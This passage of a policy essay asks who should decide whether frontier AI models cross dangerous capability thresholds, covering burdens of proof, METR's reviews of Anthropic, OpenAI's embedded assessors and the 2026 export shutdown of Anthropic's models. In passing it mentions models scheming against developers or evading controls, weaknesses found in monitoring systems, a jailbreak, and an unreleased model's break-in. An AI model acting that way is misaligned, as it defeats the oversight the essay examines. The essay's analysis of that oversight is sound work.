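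The prior matters just as much, and somebody has to choose it. The same clean result leaves a probability of about 0.8 per cent that the capability is present if the prior was 3 per cent, and 20 per cent if it was 50 per cent. A developer that has watched several earlier models fall short may sincerely choose a low prior, while an outsider who notices how quickly those models improved may choose a high one. Both can interpret the test correctly and still disagree, because the result is rarely strong enough to outweigh the prior.

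### Where the public and the developer draw the line

Whether 5.9 per cent is low enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. The cut-off from the comparison with the Governor applies here too. Withholding the model is better when the probability of danger exceeds *D* / (*D* + *H*), where *D* is the harm of wrongly delaying a harmless model and *H* is the harm of wrongly releasing a dangerous one.

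Suppose a wrongful release would do 99 times as much harm as a wrongful delay. The line for society as a whole is then 1/100, or 1 per cent. If the developer would bear all the harm from a wrongful delay but only 5 per cent of the harm from a wrongful release, it would weigh *D* against 4.95 × *D*, so its line would be 1/5.95, or about 17 per cent.

A model with a 5.9 per cent chance of being dangerous falls between the two lines. With each cost multiplied by its probability, the developer expects to lose about 0.94 × *D* by waiting and 0.29 × *D* by releasing, so it releases. The expected cost of release to society is about 5.8 × *D*, so the developer should wait. Nobody has lied, hidden a result or misread the test, so an auditor who looked only for dishonesty would find nothing wrong.

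These numbers are illustrative and open to fair criticism. Nobody knows *H*, and someone who thinks a wrongful release would be only three times as bad as a wrongful delay would put society's line at 25 per cent and release the model. The developer also doesn't bear all of *D*, because patients may wait longer for a drug and network defenders may have to do without a useful tool. But even if the developer bore only half of *D*, its line would be about 9 per cent and it would still release the model.

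Safeguards change the answer more than either of these corrections. If filters and access limits would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, *H* falls to 9.9 × *D* and society's line rises to about 9 per cent, enough to justify releasing the model with those protections. This is a good argument for assuming that a capability is present when nobody can rule it out, and applying the safeguards for it, as Anthropic does with CB-1. But the precaution inconveniences users. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to an older model. Showing that nobody can get round the filters also requires proving an absence, which raises all the same problems.

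### Who should lose when the evidence is poor

The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker accepts it. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which suits disputes where the two possible mistakes are about equally bad (when *D* equals *H*, the formula gives 50 per cent). That standard would clear a model with a 40 per cent chance of being able to help with a catastrophic attack.

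The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence doesn't meet the standard. If everyone agreed on the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, the standard alone would decide the case. The burden matters because estimates of that probability depend on tests that somebody has to design, pay for and run well.

Powell's opinion in *Ford* put the burden on the prisoner, whose earlier competence justified presuming that he was still sane. A model more capable than all its predecessors has no such record, so it makes sense to reverse the presumption. An adjudicator would presume that the model had crossed the threshold, and the developer would have to make a substantial showing that it hadn't before getting a hearing on whether to clear it. Until it did, the restrictions for that threshold would apply.

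The table compares this with the alternatives, using the illustrative 1 per cent line and the model at 5.9 per cent.

| Rule | Result at 5.9 per cent | Result if nobody runs good tests |
|---|---|---|
| A challenger must show that danger is more likely than not | Cleared | Cleared |
| The adjudicator applies the 1 per cent line, with no presumption | Restricted | Depends on the prior |
| The developer must show that the probability is below 1 per cent | Restricted | Restricted |
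| Powell's rule turned round, with the 1 per cent line at the hearing | A hearing, then restricted unless new evidence lowers the figure | Restricted without a hearing |

The last column contains the best argument for putting the burden on the developer. If a challenger has to prove danger, weak elicitation helps the developer, because a test that finds nothing gives the challenger no evidence. A developer that has to prove absence can't meet its burden with an unconvincing test, so it has a reason to run a better one. The developer also has the model, the training records and the staff who know how to get the most out of the model, while a challenger may have none of these.

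Developers can object that nobody can prove a negative. This objection defeats a standard of certainty, which would keep every powerful model restricted forever. It is weaker against a standard that tolerates a small chance, such as 1 per cent, that the capability is present, but developers may be unable to meet even that standard when the tests are no longer informative and the experts disagree. Legislators who choose a strict standard should admit that some harmless models will stay restricted for a long time. The rule could also protect the biggest developers from competition, because a small company may be unable to afford the evidence that a large one can produce.

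Limiting the presumption to models more capable than those already cleared would reduce both problems. For a weaker model, the last established finding is a clearance, so Powell's reasoning would favour its developer. Anthropic (2026) made such a comparison in May, when it judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.8 to be low and noted that the model was no more capable than one it had already assessed. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task. Small increases in capability can also add up if each new model only has to be close to the last, so each should be compared with a fixed reference model.

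### OpenAI and Anthropic argue over the yardstick

All of these rules depend on a measure of how capable a model is, and in late 2026 leaders of the two companies publicly disagreed about which measure to use. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to do this in a stage called pretraining. The loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

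Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures, though he admitted that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. He argued that developers could use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. They would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

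Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

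Kaplan also thought the measure was too easy to game, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He warned that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he saw a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also wanted developers to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

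The objection about reinforcement learning is right, and accepting it doesn't require trusting Anthropic. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were relying too heavily on pretraining as the route to more capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, made the same criticism four days before Kaplan did, noting that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Still, he found perplexity highly useful as a measure and criticised Anthropic for not naming a concrete alternative. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural thing to track and set limits on.

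Neither company's leaders were neutral, since any limit would bind their own future models. Pachocki offered a measure that misses much of what made OpenAI's models better between 2023 and 2025. Kaplan answered with a capability score that Anthropic calculates itself. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* explains that such scores can rank models, but a small step in the score may correspond to a huge change in ability or to almost none. There is no evidence that either man argued in bad faith, and both companies gave up valuable secrets. But each could honestly think the other's measure had more serious flaws, and nobody had the authority over both companies to settle the matter.

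Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders can compare the shapes of the companies' loss curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. An outside body could fix much of this by running every developer's model on the same secret collection of text and calculating the loss per character, since models divide text into tokens differently. It would still need a separate measure for reinforcement learning. Even then, a general score couldn't show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability, though it could help decide which models must start with the presumption against them.

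## Evaluators chosen, paid or admitted by the developer

Developers already let outsiders check some of their determinations. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a model or reviews a developer's evidence, but has no power to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. The most detailed public reviews come from METR, which has found mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning and published conclusions less favourable than the company's own. But METR could do this only because Anthropic gave it access, and until October 2026 Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing.

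### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and it treated skill at AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

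METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults in this survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1 per cent, so even if everyone had answered "unlikely", the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

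Five of the 16 employees initially chose a different answer, and Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in the Risk Report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But it had counted one of the five as a no even though that person never directly answered the question.

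One missing answer makes little difference in a survey this crude. The messages are a bigger problem, because Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in a way that made the model look weaker, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The wording may also have encouraged low answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

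METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. If a model did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, progress could still become much faster.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of science. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's judgment of that evidence is useful because a developer that reaches the right answer on weak evidence may reach the wrong one next time. However, a reviewer who had to decide before release would not have had the evidence from months of public use.

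### What the two sides changed

Anthropic gave a small METR team non-public documents on March 6, and they discussed them in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two versions of its review on April 27. METR assessed the Risk Report as it stood in the original version. For the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the report by admitting that one employee had never directly answered and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the survey question. On that assumption, METR dropped one significant objection and one minor one. It recommends that readers use the original version.

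Anthropic could make both corrections by editing a sentence. METR's other objections remained in the updated version, and answering them would have taken a new survey or a better argument. The exchange made Anthropic's description of its evidence more accurate without strengthening the evidence.

METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and obtained more non-public evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR also examined Anthropic's redactions to the public version and found them justified on balance.

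These exchanges give some support to Powell's view in *Ford* that a decision-maker can test expert evidence without a courtroom contest, since the missing answer emerged through correspondence, without cross-examination. But no third party could rule on the remaining disagreements, and METR had no duty to make the best case that the model had crossed the threshold.

### From a veto to redactions

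For the February review, Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, to veto publication, but it did neither. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never been published. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

Anthropic still had a veto over a later review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August report. They worked only from the internal version of that report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions.

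A developer's power to veto publication can influence a review even if the developer never uses it. Reviewers who want their work published have a reason to soften it, and readers can't tell whether they did.

The terms improved on October 15, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six staff would get this access, along with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that the company can no longer veto what they publish.

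Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is sensible. It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but it can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can read the unpublished information in confidence and share their conclusions.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. METR, which has the best terms, says it lacks expertise in chemical and biological weapons. It is therefore poorly placed to check a CB-2 finding, where the evidence depends most on expert judgment.

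### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's most ambitious review began before the new terms and ended after them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

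They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

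Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The 1.9 that Mowshowitz cited against Anthropic therefore measures how fast its models' scores are improving for any reason, not just because of AI.

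The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and list what it could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

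Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how it trains its models would help its competitors. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it, so another expert might have read it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted that it required redactions, but thought Congress should want to see the full report.

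METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. In August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) described the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two.

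METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Only someone with access to the private document could have noticed these omissions. Boeing's account of MCAS had far worse consequences, but in both cases the interested party chose how to describe its own evidence.

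### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

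Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff study the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. They can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

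Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the arrangements, saying that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from, such as those who worry about the consequences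 of speaking up, as some of Boeing's representatives did.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem fair.

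Another limit is that the pilots' assessors are studying alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If OpenAI announced another finding like the one for Astra, these agreements alone would not give anyone outside the company the job of reviewing it.

### Four questions about independence

Reports on these reviews often call the evaluators independent. AP (2026), for instance, described METR as an independent monitoring group. Whether an evaluator is independent depends on who selects it, who pays it, who can end the arrangement and who may publish the results.

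| Arrangement | Who selects? | Who pays? | Who can end it? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Anthropic | METR's funders | Anthropic | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto and redactions |
| METR inside Anthropic since October | Anthropic | METR's funders, with free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions |
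| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce, while OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI controls access, and the pilot lasts six weeks | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about unreleased models |

Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. The essay was published a month before the new terms and responded to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that every frontier developer should accept outside evaluators. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

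Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges argued that an accounting firm with comparable ties would probably have to turn down the audit. Disclosing the ties lets readers take them into account but doesn't remove them.

Developers can defend these arrangements on the grounds that few people understand frontier models well, and many of them know each other. This argument resembles the rule of necessity, but it is weaker because other evaluators exist and someone other than the developer could choose among them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve an outside reviewer is a small step towards that.

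METR takes no cash from AI companies for its reviews, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models. METR says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges pointed out that the tokens are worth a great deal of money. Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's funding through RAND, a research organisation, to Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that the money was always meant for METR but admitted having no proof.

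METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it probably doesn't depend on any single grant of that size. The free tokens seem a weak motive for a biased report, since METR could have charged fees and chose not to. The donors' shares in Anthropic are an even more indirect interest, and seem closer to the distant connection that the U.S. Supreme Court tolerated in *Dugan* than to the mayor's fees in *Tumey*.

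Anthropic's power to send METR away may be the most important objection, though Gyges treated it as the least important. METR needs access to do its work, so losing it would hurt even though no fee is at stake. Suppose an evaluator expects to do ten more reviews for a developer, and believes that a harsh report would add 20 percentage points to the chance of losing them all. By writing the harsh report, the evaluator would lose two future reviews in expectation. An honest evaluator may accept that loss, but a better arrangement would not impose it. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

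The terms on publication have improved most. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on tests of companies' most capable internal models, though each company had to approve the release of its non-public information. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is stricter, because Transluce may not publish any results about unreleased models. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out the Hugging Face break-in, so Transluce could find a similar danger and be unable to tell the public. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety.

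Gyges also thought METR was too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. But in March 2026 one METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, after three weeks of testing. A two-person team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. An evaluator can test a particular claim without watching the whole company, though 35 people could not check every determination at every developer.

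### How METR and Anthropic answer the criticism

METR claims less for itself than Amodei's comparison suggests. After its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato wrote in an online comment for METR that METR had removed some details following OpenAI's review, and that this had not affected its conclusions. He thought this was acceptable in a report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to confirm or refute, she argued, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her point also applies to any replacement for METR, because even a fully independent auditor needs a clear standard to check against.

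Anthropic says it chooses evaluators for their independence as well as their expertise, and that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial conditions. Its operational independence is less clear, because it can't continue its work inside Anthropic without the company's permission.

METR's record is the best reply to Gyges, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to act as METR did. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, pointed out the missing answer, thought a threshold might already have been crossed when the company had not said so, and told readers how much evidence Anthropic had hidden. It also reported more acceleration than its team had expected to find, according to Mowshowitz.

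But Taft's point about the Ohio mayors, that a fair procedure should not depend on finding unusually honest people, applies even to evaluators with a good record. Gyges is wrong to dismiss METR's reviews, which have given the public information it could not have gotten otherwise, though Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything.

### Auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much these arrangements can affect what inspectors report. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

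About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Separate teams repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, the researchers also linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59 per cent did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it did not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more truthful under the new one. The plants responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

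The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal because they gave auditors reason to fear getting caught. In Gujarat, a second team could put its own instrument in the same chimney. No instrument can measure whether a model could replace a leading weapons scientist, but a second team of evaluators could still test the same model with different methods to check whether the first team had missed something.

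The auditors in Gujarat also had stronger reasons to cheat than METR does. They competed for fees from the plants they inspected, and a plant that disliked its results could hire someone else. METR takes no fees, and it would lose much of its influence if people stopped trusting it. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how often AI evaluators get things wrong, though it is much better evidence that people may report differently when the inspected party no longer controls their future work.

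Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone outside the companies could assign evaluators from an approved list. In the earlier example, the evaluator would no longer lose two future reviews over a harsh report, because the developer would have no say in choosing the next evaluator. The main difficulty is the shortage of evaluators. Randomly assigning METR to judge a biological weapons threshold would sacrifice expertise for independence, so each field would need its own list. Even with only three qualified teams on a list, outside assignment would weaken the link between pleasing a developer and getting invited back.

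### A standards body run by the industry

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed creating an industry standards body. Common standards would help with Cotra's problem, because evaluators could check every developer's claims against the same definitions. They would also make it harder for one company to revise a threshold as its models approached it.

The body would not be independent in selection, payment or termination if the three companies chose its leaders, paid its costs and could leave whenever they liked. The largest developers could also write standards that suit them and burden smaller competitors, a risk that a single evaluator does not pose. A shared fund with random assignment could solve part of the problem, but only if members could not withdraw their money after a bad result.

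Gyges objected to self-regulation in general, arguing that societies mostly allow it in entertainment, where government rules would threaten free speech. American finance is a clear exception. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body funded by the brokerage firms it regulates, can fine or expel them. But the law requires most of these firms to belong, and a government agency oversees the authority's rules and decisions. Nguyen's proposal that Congress authorize a self-regulatory organization for AI is closer to this model than a voluntary club of developers would be.

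### Evaluators advise and developers decide

None of these evaluators makes the determination. OpenAI says that outside assessments "supplement" the tests it runs under its own Preparedness Framework. METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, but Anthropic doesn't have to change its finding. Evaluators would still only advise, even if the new terms gave them perfect access and complete freedom to publish.

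The dispute over automated research shows the difference. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In November, Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already, though she had not seen the unredacted report. The same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

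These positions are close, and the disagreement may be only about a matter of weeks or the meaning of a few words in the policy. But Anthropic's promise to delay and its duty to get a full outside review apply only once Anthropic itself finds that it has crossed the threshold, even if every outside evaluator concluded earlier that it had.

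## When a government official is the sole judge

Unlike an evaluator, a government official can overrule a developer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a single letter that made it switch off its two most powerful models. Giving officials this power answers the complaint that nobody outside the company decides, but it does not by itself satisfy *Ford*. The decision-maker in that case was a state governor, and seven justices still rejected his procedure.

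When an official decides, the developer is in a position like Ford's, and the Due Process Clause applies because the government is acting. No court has applied *Ford* to such a decision, and only four justices supported Marshall's objection about neutrality, but his three objections are still a useful checklist.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave several departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing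 it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get the model before the public does.

The order gives "such a determination" to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Director must consult several other officials but doesn't need their agreement. The quoted phrase is ambiguous because it follows a clause about setting the threshold and might refer only to that. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) assumes that the Director also decides which models are covered. If that reading is correct, one official both sets the threshold and applies it, as developers do now.

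The process measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under it. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. A final clause, standard in executive orders, provides that no one can enforce the order against the government. On paper, the Director has much less power than Florida's Governor had, because a developer may decline to take part and release its model anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models too narrowly.

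### The letter of June 12

Ten days after the order, the government used a different and much stronger power. At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those it employed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

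The power came from export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company immediately and privately through an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that one of the rules the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

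The two sides gave very different reasons for the letter. Rozenshtein recounted the version from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

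Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the jailbreak had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without one. If the complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then Amazon had money to lose by making it. That would make the complaint more credible, but it wouldn't settle how serious the weakness was.

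The dispute was about whether Anthropic's filters worked. Nobody questioned that the model behind them was very good at finding security flaws, so the letter was not a threshold determination of the kind the NSA Director makes. But it did rest on a disputed technical fact, and one department decided that fact by itself.

On June 26 the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, ending a nineteen-day shutdown. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted the official notice, which referred to an evaluation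 of "the diversion risks now presented". An outsider can't tell from these phrases whether Anthropic had fixed a real weakness or the government had concluded there had never been much of one.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On June 26, without waiting for a letter of its own, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quoted OpenAI as saying it did this at the government's request. Sam Altman called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

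The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the voluntary system was voluntary "in name only". That seems right for the summer of 2026. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it had just seen the government shut down its main competitor's best models. The request carried a threat because the government had recently used a power that companies can't easily challenge.

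The White House said it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had shown it to a selected group of companies, and had generally left out smaller developers and those that release open models. The White House had still not published it on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

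By then the administration had changed its public message again. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Publicly, developers were judging themselves again, while the government kept its secret review and its power over exports.

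### What Anthropic could say before the shutdown

Marshall's first objection in *Ford*, which had the most votes, was that the Governor had not heard the prisoner's side. Anthropic was in a somewhat better position than Ford. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, so the two sides had talked before June 12. The government also kept talking to Anthropic afterwards and then changed its mind.

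But nothing in the process required officials to listen. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It reviewed a report that it "believed" was the basis of the order. A company can't properly answer evidence it has to guess at, even if it can call the Commerce Secretary. A smaller developer without such contacts would have had even less chance.

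The executive order does little to fix this. It lets a developer "engage" the government about whether a model is covered, but it doesn't require the NSA Director to read what the developer submits or to explain the decision. The people a dangerous model might harm and the customers who lose a useful one have no part in the process.

### Experts whom nobody could question

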